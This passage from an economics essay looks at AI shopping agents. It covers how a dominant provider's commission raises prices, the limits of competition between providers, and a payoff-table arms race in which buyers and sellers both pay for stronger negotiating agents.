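If most buyers shop through one provider's agent, sellers need that provider's permission to reach those buyers. Suppose two sellers compete to sell the game, and the provider charges them a commission of t on each sale. Competition brings the price down to t, so the provider earns t × (1 − t), which is highest when t is 0.5. Buyers then get 0.125, the same as they got from a single seller, while the provider gets 0.25 and the sellers get nothing.

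The advocate in this market is loyal to its user in one sense, because it always finds the lowest available price, but the commission has raised every price the advocate can find. Comparing the advocate's choices with other offers from the same sellers would not reveal the increase, but comparing them with what those sellers charge customers who buy directly might.

Competition between providers would help, though perhaps less than expected, because a seller can reach a particular user only through the advocate that user has chosen. This gives even a small provider some power over sellers. Providers that compete for users might pass part of the commission on to them through lower subscription prices. Shahidi and colleagues warn that if successful providers need to own the underlying AI models, the market for agents could become as concentrated as the market for those models. They therefore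 want regulators to protect access to essential infrastructure and require systems to work together. One of the chapter's five authors works for Amazon, which has its own shopping agent and blocks outside ones.

### Paying for stronger agents

The remaining threat arises when both sides spend money to gain an advantage over each other. Suppose a buyer and a seller have 0.50 to divide, and equally capable agents split it evenly. Either side can pay 0.05 for a stronger agent, which wins an extra 0.10 from a basic one. Two strong agents also split the 0.50 evenly.

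| | Seller uses a basic agent | Seller uses a stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer uses a basic agent** | Buyer 0.25, seller 0.25 | Buyer 0.15, seller 0.30 |
| **Buyer uses a stronger agent** | Buyer 0.30, seller 0.15 | Buyer 0.20, seller 0.20 |

Each side does better by paying for the stronger agent, whatever the other side does. Both therefore pay, and each ends up with 0.20 instead of 0.25. The 0.10 they lose in total goes to AI companies, which spend part of it on computing power and keep the rest as profit.

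Such a race is plausible because a stronger agent can change who gets the money, as Project Deal found with Anthropic's models. But stronger agents also closed more deals in Project Deal, and the table doesn't include that effect. If the upgrade created at least 0.10 in new value for the two sides to share, they would lose nothing by paying for it.

How far the race goes depends on what agents cost. Shahidi and colleagues point out that human negotiators can charge high fees because the best ones are scarce, while software is easy to copy. That should keep agents cheap. However, if an agent bargains better when it uses more computing power, people will pay more for it as the stakes rise, and could justify spending far more on an agent to buy a house than to buy headphones. Shahidi and colleagues expect the benefit of extra computing power to shrink eventually. In the example, both sides stop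 buying upgrades once the next one would gain them less than the 0.05 it costs.

The two sides may not stop upgrading their agents at the same point. A company that develops a better sales agent can spread the cost over millions of transactions. If this cuts its cost to 0.005 per deal while a buyer would pay 0.12 for an equally strong agent, only the company upgrades. The buyer then gets 0.15 and the company 0.345. An advocate's provider can also spread its costs over many users, so the buyer's disadvantage depends on whether the provider has enough users and passes the savings on.
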